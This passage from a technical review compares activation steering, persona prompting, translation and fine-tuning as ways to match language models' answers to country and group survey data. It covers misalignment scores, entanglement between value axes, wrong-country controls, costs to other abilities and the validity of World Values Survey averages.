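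| DISCA | Survey profiles of three age groups and the whole population | 0.346 |

Steering reduced misalignment by about 5%, compared with 20% for the persona ensemble and 24% for DISCA, the paper's own method. The researchers added a vector for each country to the residual stream at layer 32, with α = 1.5. They built each vector from contrasting instructions. For example, one instruction told the model to answer as someone from the country with a trait that the World Values Survey finds there, and the other told it to answer with the opposite values. Only the first of these names the country. If all the pairs follow this pattern, the vector mixes the country's values with the effect of mentioning any country.

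The researchers acknowledge that a better search for the direction, such as one using other prompt pairs or several layers, might improve the result. They describe a single layer and strength for steering, but they set DISCA's parameters while prototyping on three models and five countries, and all five countries are in the final test. They also suggest that one fixed direction is a poor fit for six attributes. Matching a country might require more weight on the number of lives and less on social status, but a single vector changes both at once.

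Prompting was just as sensitive to how the researchers set it up. The persona ensemble scored 0.364 with long descriptions but 0.460 with one-sentence descriptions, which is slightly worse than no intervention. The length of the descriptions had four times the effect of the steering vector. If the researchers had tried only the short descriptions, steering would have appeared to work better than prompting.

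The steering gain of 0.024 is also small enough that differences in setup could explain it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison, and the researchers ran the alternatives as separate jobs from DISCA. For another model, Qwen2.5-14B, two sets of answers to the same dilemmas, both without intervention, scored 0.468 and 0.403, a difference of 0.065.

Even a real gain might have nothing to do with the country, because the misalignment score can improve when decisions simply become less extreme. Suppose 75% of people would spare the young and a model does so with a probability of 0.99. Anything that pulls the model toward 0.5 brings it closer to the human figure at first. Random dropout, which disables random parts of the network and averages eight runs, uses no information about any country, yet it did better than steering. Dividing Phi-4's score gap between the two options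 by 3 gives a misalignment score of 0.420, and dividing it by 8 gives 0.381. The researchers treat these results as a diagnostic, since choosing the best divisor requires the human answers, but they note this weakness in the score. Any gain from steering could come from the same flattening that distorts survey distances.

DISCA also benefits from flattening, though it probably does more than that. It gives the model each dilemma under four persona prompts and averages the gaps between the scores for options A and B. That average alone reaches 0.378 on Phi-4. DISCA then applies a small refinement and pulls each decision toward a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country. By the last dilemma, the running average has 93% of the weight, so the answer depends very little on the dilemma. The refinement contributes nothing, because combining the persona average with the running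 average scores 0.344 without it, slightly better than the full method.

One result does suggest that the model's priorities changed. Under DISCA, the average correlation between Phi-4's six preferences and the human ones rose from 0.08 to 0.56. Making all decisions uniformly less extreme should leave the order of the preferences mostly intact, so it would not explain a rise of that size. The paper does not report this correlation for steering.

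DISCA gets better scores but uses more computing time. It needs ten prompt evaluations per dilemma and took about 3.6 times as long as the model alone, whereas adding a vector takes almost no extra time.

### The same method on survey questions

The researchers also tested DISCA on public opinion questions but did not include activation steering, so these results only compare ways of prompting. On their subset of GlobalOpinionQA, DISCA reduced Qwen2.5-7B's Jensen–Shannon distance from the human answers from 0.367 to 0.319. Averaging the probabilities from the same four personas gave 0.359. The researchers reduced four-point scales to two options for this test. They also applied the running average only to DISCA, which makes the comparison uneven.

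A second test removed both problems by using 560 Pew questions with their original answer options and no running average. It also excluded World Values Survey questions so that the personas could not reproduce the data used to build them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.613 | 0.669 |
| Survey-profile prompt | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| DISCA | 0.584 | 0.611 |
| Average of the four personas | 0.569 | 0.588 |

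Simple averaging did best on both models. The survey-profile prompt also helped here, though it made no difference on the crash dilemmas, presumably because a description of a country's religiosity and trust is more useful for answering Pew questions than for deciding whom a car should hit. A steering vector that outperformed this prompt on crash dilemmas might well do worse than it on a survey.

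### Learning a vector from a person's survey answers

VISTA, from Xu and colleagues, learns to produce a steering vector from a person's answers to the World Values Survey instead of from contrasting prompts. The researchers used answers from 5,652 American and British respondents and rewrote the questions as 226 choices between first-person statements, such as that religion is or is not important in the person's life. Nearly all the choices had two options, and the researchers split longer scales at the midpoint.

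A small network called the value model compresses about 130 of a respondent's answers into a profile of 32 numbers. A second network turns the profile into a vector of fixed length, which goes into the residual stream at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B. Training adjusts the second network so that the steered model assigns higher probabilities to the answers of 3,956 respondents, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The test used 73,288 answers from 848 other people.

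The main alternative was the same language model with the same 130 or so answers written into its prompt. The table shows the percentage of test answers each method predicted correctly. Contested items are those where at most about 71% of training respondents agreed.

| Method | All items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the person's own profile | 64.87 | 55.48 |
| Steered with an average profile | 63.31 | 51.93 |
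| Person's answers in the prompt | 62.25 | 55.16 |
| Value model alone, own profile | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Value model alone, no profile | 72.7 | 58.7 |

Steering was 2.61 points more accurate than prompting overall, but only 0.32 points more accurate on contested items. Much of the overall lead does not come from information about the individual. Steering with an average profile was already 1.06 points more accurate than a prompt containing 130 of the person's own answers. The steering network had been trained on thousands of people's answers to the same 226 items, while the prompt included no answers from other people.

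Xu and colleagues write that they used training data to correct the prompted model's scores for each item. Such a correction could learn to pick the most common answer to each item, which would be right about 73% of the time. Since the prompted model scored only 62.25% on the World Values Survey, they probably did not apply the correction there. Doing so would be an easy way to make the comparison fairer.

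On contested items, where personal information matters most, the prompt used that information at least as well as the vector did. Replacing another person's answers with the right person's raised accuracy by 4.60 points for prompting and 3.60 for steering. Over all items, the order was reversed, with gains of 1.81 and 2.28 points. (The paper contradicts itself on the first of these. In a breakdown of the same answers by majority and minority opinion, the prompt is 3.5 points worse with the right person's answers than with someone else's.)

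The value model predicted 78.9% of answers without any language model, far more than either method. Most of what it had learned about people therefore did not carry over into Llama's answers, and using the language model made survey predictions worse. VISTA makes more sense for applying a person's values to tasks that the value model can't do, such as writing.

The evidence for that is modest. On PrimeX, a set of opinion questions answered by 858 Americans, steering beat prompting by only 0.41 points on multiple-choice accuracy. When the model wrote its opinions out, a personal profile moved the text toward the respondent's side 1.2 points more often than an average profile did. Prompting also led the model to recite the person's general beliefs about the world in 77.6% of texts, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. But for writing, VISTA places 16 learned vectors at the start of the input, which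 is closer to prompting than to activation steering. Its lead of nearly ten points in a test with simulated food preferences also came from this prompt-like method.

VISTA's practical advantage is that it doesn't have to reprocess 130 answers with every question. It also needs fewer answers, since about eight gave 94% of the accuracy gain from the full set when VISTA chose which questions to ask.

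### Training a vector on group opinions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, trained vectors to reproduce response distributions directly. For each group, they look for the vector Δ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ) + penalty(Δ)

where Pᵢ is the group's distribution on training question i and Qᵢ is the model's distribution with Δ added at one layer. The penalty favors vectors with few nonzero components. Without it, a vector of 4,096 numbers could fit a small set of training questions perfectly and fail on new ones.

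Llama 3 8B was tested on OpinionQA for four American groups: people with high incomes, people with low incomes, political moderates and people in the Northeast. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group's answers was 3.200 with a plain prompt, 2.074 with ten examples in the prompt and 0.273 with a trained steering vector.

The measure exaggerates steering's advantage. In the earlier example, the human shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the model's distribution first and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.92 for a model that always gives the most common answer, 2.30 for one that always gives the least common answer, and only 0.12 for one that gives every option an equal share. A vector that only spread out the model's answers could therefore produce most of the improvement. The four groups' scores are also very similar, from 0.260 to 0.288. Nguyen and colleagues do not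 report a score for equal shares or for one group's vector on another group's answers, either of which would help show whether this happened.

### What country prompts achieve in larger models

The steering experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may respond better to prompts, which would leave less room for a steering vector to improve the results. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested three kinds of country prompt on four larger models. The first prompt states that the user is from the country, the second asks the model to answer as if it were from there, and the third asks how someone from there would answer. A fourth condition only translates the question.

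Most of the distances are normalized Wasserstein distances, which range from 0 to 1. The first column gives the distance between the model's answers and human answers when the question is in English and names no country. The other columns show how much each prompt reduced that distance, so a negative number means the model's answers moved further from the human ones.

| Model | Starting distance | Translation only | "I am from" | "Answer as if" | "How would someone answer" |
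|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

(The starting distance varies slightly between conditions because the models declined to answer different questions. The table uses the one for the last prompt.)

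Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance by 21%, more than twice as much as asking the model to answer as a person from the country. Dang and colleagues used the second kind of prompt in their steering experiment, so they may have compared their vectors with a weaker prompt than necessary. Their small models might not show the same difference between the two prompts, but this would be easy to test.

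The remaining distances look large partly because the researchers compared a single answer from each model with a whole distribution of human answers. If the human shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even the best single answer is 0.27 away after normalization, so GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.270 could come mostly from giving one answer. Prompts that ask for percentages avoid this problem. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 stated percentages as a German would and had a distance of only 0.087, although on different questions.

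Prompts helped most on religion, including the importance of God, which is one of the ten items on the cultural map. They helped little or made results worse on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. The countries where prompting was most successful included Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and those where it was least successful included Britain, Canada and the United States. A steering study that uses the cultural map and countries far from the Western average therefore tests its vector where a good prompt already works well. Institutional trust would be a more useful test, because prompts leave the most room for improvement there.

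### Changing the language of the prompt

Translation alone did little in that study, but Liu and colleagues found a benefit. They translated the instructions, examples and questions into eight languages and tested eight models on ten countries, with three types of prompt. Using the country's language brought the answers closer in more than 82% of the 240 combinations. These are the average alignment scores for two countries, where 1 is a perfect match:

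| Prompt | China, English | China, Chinese | Germany, English | Germany, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real response distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Translation helped about as much as an English instruction to answer as someone from the country, and the two effects were additive. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested. When GPT-5 already had the instruction, translation raised its score by less than 0.003 for China and hardly changed it for Germany.

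The two studies most likely disagree because the models answered in different formats. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, while the other study asked for a single answer. Durmus and colleagues, who used option-token probabilities, also found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The two studies also used different human data. The single-answer study compared the model's answers in each language with those of everyone interviewed in that language, across several countries for Spanish or Arabic, while Liu and colleagues compared each translation with one country.

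The last row of the table is the most relevant to steering. Choosing α for each country uses that country's survey results, so a fair comparison should let the prompt use some of them too. Including five real distributions in the prompt helped with China but slightly lowered the average score for Germany in English.

### Fine-tuning and regional models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training and can use far more data than a prompt can, but it has not clearly matched surveys better. For example, the fine-tuned OpinionGPT did slightly better than prompting, but raising the sampling temperature improved prompting by about the same amount.

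*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, also from 2026, tested models that developers had adapted to a particular language. With the prediction prompt, Airavata, an instruction-tuned Hindi model, moved 0.031 closer to Indian answers, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.093 closer. Jais, an Arabic model, moved 0.022 away from the answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while all four large models moved closer. These numbers measure improvement, so a regional model that started out closer to its home country would have less room to improve. Jais is also small, with eight billion parameters, and general training in a language differs from training on survey answers.

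Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning, but on word tasks. With their vector, trained on ten examples, the model translated 79.5% of English words into French correctly, against 68.1% with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices. For German, the scores were closer, at 62.0% and 60.6%. The paper also lists scores for two other tuning methods, but these are identical to the scores it gives for its own vector on two other language models, so at least one set must be a copying error.

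### Where a vector might still help

The case for steering is strongest when a small model does not act on what its prompt says, as with Qwen, where the vector strengthened the effect of the country description. In the crash dilemmas, the vector replaced the prompt and did worse than a set of well-written personas. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain why their results differ, but combining the methods looks more promising than using either alone.

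A steering vector also makes sense when the information would take up a long prompt and the model has to answer many questions. The benefit would be less computation, so steering would only need to match the prompt's accuracy. VISTA roughly matches it for American and British individuals. It is still unknown whether the same approach works for whole countries, especially those with few respondents in the training data.

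None of these studies compares a country's steering vector with a prompt that asks for a prediction, or with fine-tuning on the same survey answers. Qwen3-235B would be a good model for the first comparison. Its weights are public, and the prediction prompt has already given a baseline distance of 0.283 on 101 World Values Survey questions.

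## Whether steering changes only the intended values

Steering can move a model closer to Vietnam on the cultural map and also change it in unintended ways. The vector may shift values it was not built to change, or make the model worse at unrelated tasks. It may also move the model away from its default answers in a direction that suits many other countries as well as it suits Vietnam. The distance to the target country doesn't show whether any of these has happened, so each needs to be measured separately.

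### Movement on the other axis

To measure how far a vector for one axis of the map also moves the model along the other, Dang and colleagues define the entanglement ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the targeted axis|

If a vector for self-expression moves a model 1.0 unit toward self-expression and 0.77 units toward secular values, E is 0.77. A perfectly selective vector would have an E of 0. An E of 1 or more means the unintended movement is at least as large as the intended one.

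| Model | Method | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Vector alone | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | Hybrid 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Vector alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| | Hybrid 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | Vector alone | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| | Hybrid 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

None of the models comes close to selective control. Adding the detailed country prompt (Hybrid 1) reduced the overall ratio for all three, most for Llama, although Llama's 0.53 has a standard deviation of 0.19. The prompt also reduced the ratio in legal dilemmas for every model but raised it slightly in workplace dilemmas. Dang and colleagues suggest that models represent professional norms as an especially tightly coupled set of values. The increase could also be due to the particular workplace dilemmas used, since each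 setting had only about ten test dilemmas per survey item.

The ratio becomes unstable when the intended movement is small. At α = 0.2, the self-expression vector moved Qwen 0.0013 units along its own axis overall, so a side movement of 0.1 would give an E of 77. Qwen's average of 0.81 must therefore come from settings where the vector moved it further. The ratio also does not reflect the direction of the side movement. A vector that makes a model more self-expressive and more secular gets the same E as one that makes it more self-expressive and more traditional, although only the first combination is common among real countries.

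### Does the side movement mirror human values?

Countries' positions on the two axes are correlated (0.474). Dang and colleagues interpret the side movement as a reflection of this real connection between values, and not necessarily as a flaw.

The published numbers fit that reading only partly, though this is an inference from them, not a result of the paper. If both axes have the same spread across countries, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 units higher on the other. E should then be about 0.47 if the vectors reproduced the human pattern. With vectors alone it was 0.72 to 0.81, or 50% to 70% higher. Only Llama under Hybrid 1 comes near the human figure. Unequal scales don't easily explain the excess, because stretching one axis raises the expected ratio for one vector and lowers it for the other. Noise might explain some of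 it, since E uses absolute values and random movements along the unintended axis can't cancel out.

A rival explanation is that both vectors share a general direction. In both sets of dilemmas, the positive pole is the answer a liberal respondent in a rich country would tend to give, so each vector may partly encode "the liberal answer". Some dilemmas also involve both axes. The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, so a vector for traditional values ought to affect them.

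Dang and colleagues' plotted paths favor this explanation. If each vector had an E of 0.474 and moved both coordinates in the same direction, the two paths would diverge by about 39 degrees. At 0.77 they would diverge by only about 15 degrees, and the plotted paths do nearly overlap. If both vectors moved the model along exactly the same line, their two ratios would be reciprocals, such as 0.5 and 2, and would average at least 1. The published averages are lower than that, so if they cover both vectors, the shared direction can't explain the whole effect, and each vector may also have an effect specific to its own axis.

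A general direction could also explain Gemma's odd result for Denmark, where steering moved the model closer to the Danes on one axis and farther away on the other. A single push toward traditional and survival values would do this if unsteered Gemma is more secular than the Danes but less self-expressive.

### Removing what the vectors share

Researchers can test for a shared direction by removing it and steering again. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, did this for four values that people bring to questions about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Their main experiments used the same small Llama model as Dang and colleagues. They built each vector from the difference between the model's activations under a prompt emphasizing the value and under a neutral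 prompt.

These vectors overlapped heavily, and 70.8% of their variance lay along a single shared direction. The correction works by subtracting some of the other vectors. Take two vectors, d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, whose directions have a cosine of 0.8 (where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Adding d₁ alone also pushes the model 0.8 units along d₂. Adding 2.78 × d₁ − 2.22 × d₂ instead pushes it 2.78 − 2.22 × 0.8 = 1 unit along d₁ and 2.78 × 0.8 − 2.22 = 0 units along d₂. For any number of vectors, the coefficients are

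α = G⁻¹w

where w lists the requested emphasis on each value and G is the table of overlaps between the vectors, called the Gram matrix.

This guarantees a clean push inside the model but not a clean change in its answers. To check the answers, Pan and colleagues had another language model compare steered and unsteered responses to 200 questions. Their net steering effect is

target effect − spillover

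The target effect is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found that the steered response emphasized the intended value more. Spillover is the average of the same percentage for the other three values. A result of 50% means that steering made no difference.

Without the correction, the target effect was 55.2% and spillover was 49.4%, for a net effect of 5.9 points after rounding. With it, the target effect was 56.8% and spillover was 42.9%, for a net effect of 14.0 points. About 80% of the improvement came from making the responses emphasize the other values less. That may be what a user wants, since a response of limited length can't emphasize everything. But if the aim is to leave the other values unchanged, the ideal spillover is 50%, and the uncorrected vectors were closer to it. A cultural steering study that adopts this measure should report the target effect and spillover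 separately.

Overlapping vectors do not always produce overlapping behavior. The four vectors shared most of their variance, yet uncorrected steering with one of them left the average emphasis on the other values almost unchanged. But when Pan and colleagues worked with eight or ten values, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the intended one.

Pan and colleagues' work gives some reason to doubt Dang and colleagues' conclusion that models store values in an entangled form. Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect from the model's activations which values a question involved. The directions those classifiers used were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.20. The model therefore distinguishes the values internally, and at least some of the overlap between steering vectors comes from how researchers build them. Every vector here came from comparing a prompt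 with special instructions to a neutral one, so the shared direction may simply represent being told to emphasize something.

The corrected vectors did no better than plain prompting. An instruction to emphasize the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected vectors' 14.0. The instruction's effect varied by a factor of two across natural phrasings. Combining the instruction with corrected steering gave a net effect of 27.7 points. On the cultural map, too, a vector and a prompt together worked better than either alone. The correction helped less on a larger, eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where the best net effect was 6.0 points.

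### Comparing vectors with the circle of human values

A stricter standard requires changes in untargeted values to follow the pattern in which people combine values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values models this pattern as a circle, with compatible values (such as benevolence and concern for all people) close together and conflicting ones (such as independence and conformity) on opposite sides.

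Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors reproduce this circle. They built a vector for each of 20 values and calculated how similar every pair of vectors was. The theory predicts a similarity of

cos(k × 18°)

for two values k steps apart on the circle. Neighbors should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites −1. The researchers then compared the predicted and actual similarities by rank correlation.

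The correlation depended heavily on how the steering vector was built. On the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the averaging method that Dang and colleagues use gave 0.46, and a refinement of it gave 0.51. Methods that train a vector directly to produce the desired answers gave 0.12 or less, although they changed the targeted value about as well. A vector can therefore steer effectively without representing how values relate to one another.

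The correlations were much lower after instruction tuning, falling from 0.46 to 0.24 for the averaging method. The correlations also tended to be lower in smaller models. The three models on the cultural map are all instruction-tuned and less than half this size, so their vectors probably follow the human pattern only loosely.

The methods that reproduced the circle also did better in a test of behavior. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model toward each value in turn and measured how its answers on the other 19 changed. With the averaging methods, compatible values tended to rise and opposed ones to fall, while the changes from the trained vectors showed little pattern.

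The design can't settle whether entanglement mirrors human values, although this result appears to support that view. Before comparing the vectors, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 from each one, which removes any direction they share. In the behavioral test, they likewise subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average tendency to change. These steps are reasonable for testing whether the remaining differences follow the theory, but they mean that a large general shift, the main concern for the cultural map, could exist alongside a good match to the circle.

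The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ suggests, because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Some of the texts carry several value labels, which alone would make vectors for neighboring values similar. When the researchers repeated the analysis with texts that mostly had a single label, the correlations fell but remained significant, and the averaging methods still outperformed the trained vectors.

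### Toward this country or merely away from the default

A steering vector that changed only the intended values might still not be specific to one country, because a single general shift moves a model's answers closer to survey answers from India, Mexico and Vietnam.

The size of a change does not reliably show whether it goes in the right direction. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports how much its country prompts changed models' answers and how much closer the answers came to those of humans. When asked to predict how someone from the country would answer, GPT-5.4 changed its answers by 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 but came only 0.073 closer to the human answers. When told that the user was from the country, it changed them by 0.166 and came 0.007 closer. The gain cannot exceed the change, so these prompts achieved 28% and 4% of the maximum. The 28% is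 a better result than it appears, because the models gave single answers. If the human shares on four options are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that sensibly switches from option 3 to option 2 gains only 40% of the distance it moves.

Even a gain equal to the whole change would not show that a method is specific to one country. That takes a wrong-country control, in which researchers steer the model with one country's material and score it against another's. If P_t is the human response distribution in country t and Q_s is the model's distribution when steered toward country s, the quantity of interest is

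specificity = distance(P_t, Q_s) − distance(P_t, Q_t)

A positive value means that country t's own material works better than country s's. If the method only flattens the model's answers or pushes them in the same direction for every country, the value will be close to zero, however much the method improves the match with the survey.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, ran this control for groups within the United States. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, using the response distributions of 22 groups. On new questions, the average normalized Wasserstein distance fell from 0.173 with a prompt alone to 0.106 after fine-tuning. Giving every answer option an equal share would have scored 0.178. They recognized that the model might simply have learned to answer more like Americans in general.

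Comparing two tables of distances tests whether a model uses the name of an education group in its prompt. The first table contains the distance between the human answers of every pair of groups, from people who did not finish high school to people with postgraduate degrees. These distances grow as the groups' levels of education diverge. The second contains the distance between each group's human answers and the model's answers when the prompt names each of the groups. It should show the same pattern if the model uses the name. The fine-tuned model's table did, even though the training data included only two of the six groups. The original model's table did not, which means that naming a group in the prompt gave that model almost no useful information. The average distance alone would not have revealed this.

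Suh and colleagues show this comparison as a visual pattern rather than a single score, and a model could reproduce the pattern while still being far from every group. But the comparison suits countries well. Four target countries give a table of 16 distances, one for each pairing of a steered model with a country. Each steered model should be closest to its target country and farther from countries whose people differ more from the target population.

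*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses prompts to give American and Chinese models a persona from either country, then compares their answers with those of American and Chinese participants. On World Values Survey questions, the answers were closer to participants whose nationality matched the persona. On average, personas worked better for the country the model did not come from. With only two countries, though, a generic "not American" persona might also have brought the models closer to Chinese participants.

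### What happens with the wrong country's profile

DISCA, the persona-based method that did better than activation steering on crash dilemmas, did poorly on a wrong-country control. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* reports a test in which each of 20 countries received a random other country's survey profile, or the profile of the most distant country available. Lower misalignment is better:

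| Profile given to DISCA | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own | 0.3561 | 0.3949 |
| A random other country's | 0.3571 | 0.4124 |
| The most distant country's | 0.3589 | 0.4162 |

On the smaller model, using another country's profile instead of a country's own made almost no difference. Measured from that model's misalignment of 0.449 without DISCA, a random country's profile gave about 99% of the improvement that the country's own profile did, and the most distant country's profile gave about 97%. On the larger model, a wrong profile left misalignment about 0.02 higher, and only the increase from the most distant profile was statistically distinguishable from zero. For each model and each kind of wrong profile, a country's own profile was better in only 10 to 12 of 20 cases.

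The larger model has two scores without DISCA, 0.468 and 0.403, and the choice of baseline affects how much of the improvement depends on the right profile. Compared with 0.468, a random wrong profile kept about three-quarters of the improvement. Compared with 0.403, even the right profile helped very little, and the wrong ones left the model worse off than no intervention.

The researchers also kept each country's profile and scored the model's answers against human answers from a randomly assigned country, repeating this 1,000 times. The correct assignment did no better than the random ones, with p-values of about 0.75 to 1.00. The researchers accept that the improvement on crash dilemmas does not show that the profiles are specific to their countries.

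The result might differ for survey questions, where describing a country's values helped more. It is still a useful warning, because DISCA reduced misalignment on all seven models in the main experiment, and a reader who saw only those results could easily have credited the improvement to the country profiles.

### Swapping the vector and the prompt separately

For the hybrid methods of Dang and colleagues, a wrong-country control has to separate the vector's effect from the prompt's. Only Hybrid 2 has a separate vector for each country, so researchers could combine its Vietnam vector with the Mexico prompt, and its Mexico vector with the Vietnam prompt, at equal strength. If the answers match the prompt's country despite the swapped vector, the vector amplifies the prompt's effect whichever country the prompt names.

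Some evidence suggests that such amplifiers exist. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* studies questions with a default American answer and a local one, such as which of two first names is common "here". It reports preliminary evidence for a universal vector that moves answers toward whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. The vector would make the model answer locally, with the prompt's language determining which place counts as local.

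A universal vector could be very useful, but it would be limited by how precisely the prompt's cue identifies a country. Language can be an imprecise cue because many countries share one. Liu and colleagues found that changing the prompt's language works better when only one country uses that language, and they suggest that Spanish may lead models to express the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries. A universal vector combined with a Spanish prompt might therefore move a model toward the values of both Mexico and Argentina. Scoring the model against survey data from both countries would test this.

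### The cost to other abilities

To find out whether steering damages a model more generally, Dang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They drew equally on questions that depend on culture, questions that don't, and general knowledge. The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over the four target countries:

| Condition | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
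|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, no country prompt | 0.608 | 0.585 | 0.734 |
| Detailed prompt alone | 0.562 | 0.598 | 0.719 |
| Vector alone | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.707 |
| Hybrid 1 | 0.536 | 0.575 | 0.700 |
| Hybrid 2 | 0.530 | 0.567 | 0.704 |

The largest drop was Gemma's under Hybrid 2, from 0.608 to 0.530. Dang and colleagues call the overall loss moderate. That seems too mild for Gemma, which lost about 22% of its advantage over the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The detailed prompt alone lowered Gemma's score by 4.6 points, and adding the vector lowered it by another 3.2. Llama and Qwen lost between one and four points. With 1,000 questions, a single score has a margin of error of about three points, so the smaller losses could be due to chance, although comparing answers to the same questions should reduce that error.

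Averaging over countries may hide larger losses in some of them. Under Hybrid 1, Gemma's steering strength was 0.06 for Denmark and 0.35 for India, so the loss was presumably larger for India. Separate scores for the three kinds of question would also help, because a model playing Minh from Vietnam might reasonably answer a culture-dependent question differently but should not get worse at arithmetic.

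Dang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model and which rises when text becomes garbled. Over the first 128 tokens of the models' output, it was close to normal at α = 0.2 and rose gradually at higher strengths. But seven of the 12 combinations of model and country under Hybrid 1 used a strength above 0.2, including three Llama combinations at 0.54. The published curves also cover only the vector alone, without a country prompt. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing either, since bland or repetitive text can be highly predictable.

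Dang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't fully capture damage to open-ended writing, instruction-following or multi-step reasoning. The checks also don't cover whether a steered model still refuses dangerous requests, or whether it can accurately describe another country's views when asked. This last ability matters particularly for cultural steering, because a model steered toward Vietnam that can no longer explain what Danes think has lost knowledge.

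In open-ended writing, steering may have fewer side effects than prompting. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* used 24 story prompts and generated 30 versions of each. Stating the country in the prompt made the stories more alike and more stereotyped, while steered stories stayed as varied as stories written with no country stated. The steering vectors came from questions about local context rather than value dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to the cultural map. Running the same story prompts with Qwen's vector and Minh's description, separately and together, would show whether it does.

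## What a survey match shows about cultural competence

Suppose a steered model's answers match Vietnam's on survey questions that played no part in tuning it, and match Vietnam better than any other country. A developer might conclude that the model is ready to serve Vietnamese users. That conclusion depends on three claims:

1. Survey averages capture a country's values.
2. A model that matches the averages represents those values.
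3. A model that represents the values acts well in practice.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. The survey could record Vietnamese opinion accurately while the model merely repeats its prompt. Or the model could represent Vietnamese values well but give wrong answers about what to bring to a Vietnamese wedding.

### From survey averages to a country's values

Comparing countries by their averages makes sense only if a question means much the same thing in each. Signing a petition, one of the ten items behind the cultural map, is a small gesture in Denmark but takes courage where the authorities punish people for it. A low average there may reflect fear more than a lack of interest in self-expression.

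Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested statistically whether sets of survey items measure the same value in every country. If they do, people's answers to those items should be related in about the same way everywhere. They found this only among a small number of wealthy democracies. Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that this is the wrong standard for national averages. They argue that an index of values is sound if countries' scores correlate with other facts about those countries, such as how democratic they are, even when the items barely correlate among individuals. For example, if nearly everyone in a country rates the importance of God at 10 out of 10, the answers vary too little to correlate with anything, but the average is still informative.

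The dispute matters more for the map than for single questions. A model can reproduce the share of Vietnamese people who would never sign a petition, whatever that answer means to them. But we can say that the model is now as self-expressive as the Vietnamese, or use one vector for "secular values" in every country, only if Welzel and Inglehart are right. Dang and colleagues' check with 65 Vietnamese participants is a reason for caution, since it supported only one of the five items on the survival to self-expression axis.

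Some countries' positions also rest on fewer items than other countries' do. Daryani and colleagues split the ten items into 13 components and found at least one missing in nine of their 40 countries. China and Egypt each have ten components, and Iraq has eight. The gaps are mostly in politically and morally sensitive questions, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The choice of items can also change how a country appears to move over time. On these components, Vietnam appears to reverse direction over three survey waves, but on Welzel's alternative measures of the same two dimensions its path is nearly straight.

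Even a perfectly comparable national average is a poor guide to individuals, so a model that answers like the average Indian will be wrong about a great many Indians. Daryani and colleagues scaled each item by the spread of individual answers, pooled across all countries. On that scale, the average country is only 0.40 units from the center of the map. National averages are therefore close together compared with the differences between people, and most disagreement about God or abortion is probably within countries.

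The averages also go out of date. The latest data in the study are from 2017 for Argentina, 2018 for Brazil and Germany, and 2023 for India. Of the 40 countries, 36 had moved across the map at a rate of at least 0.13 units per decade. If Argentina moved in a straight line at that minimum rate, it would now be about 0.12 units from its surveyed position. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most accurate of the four prompted models in the study, was on average 0.153 units from the surveyed positions, so this change could be nearly as large as the model's error.

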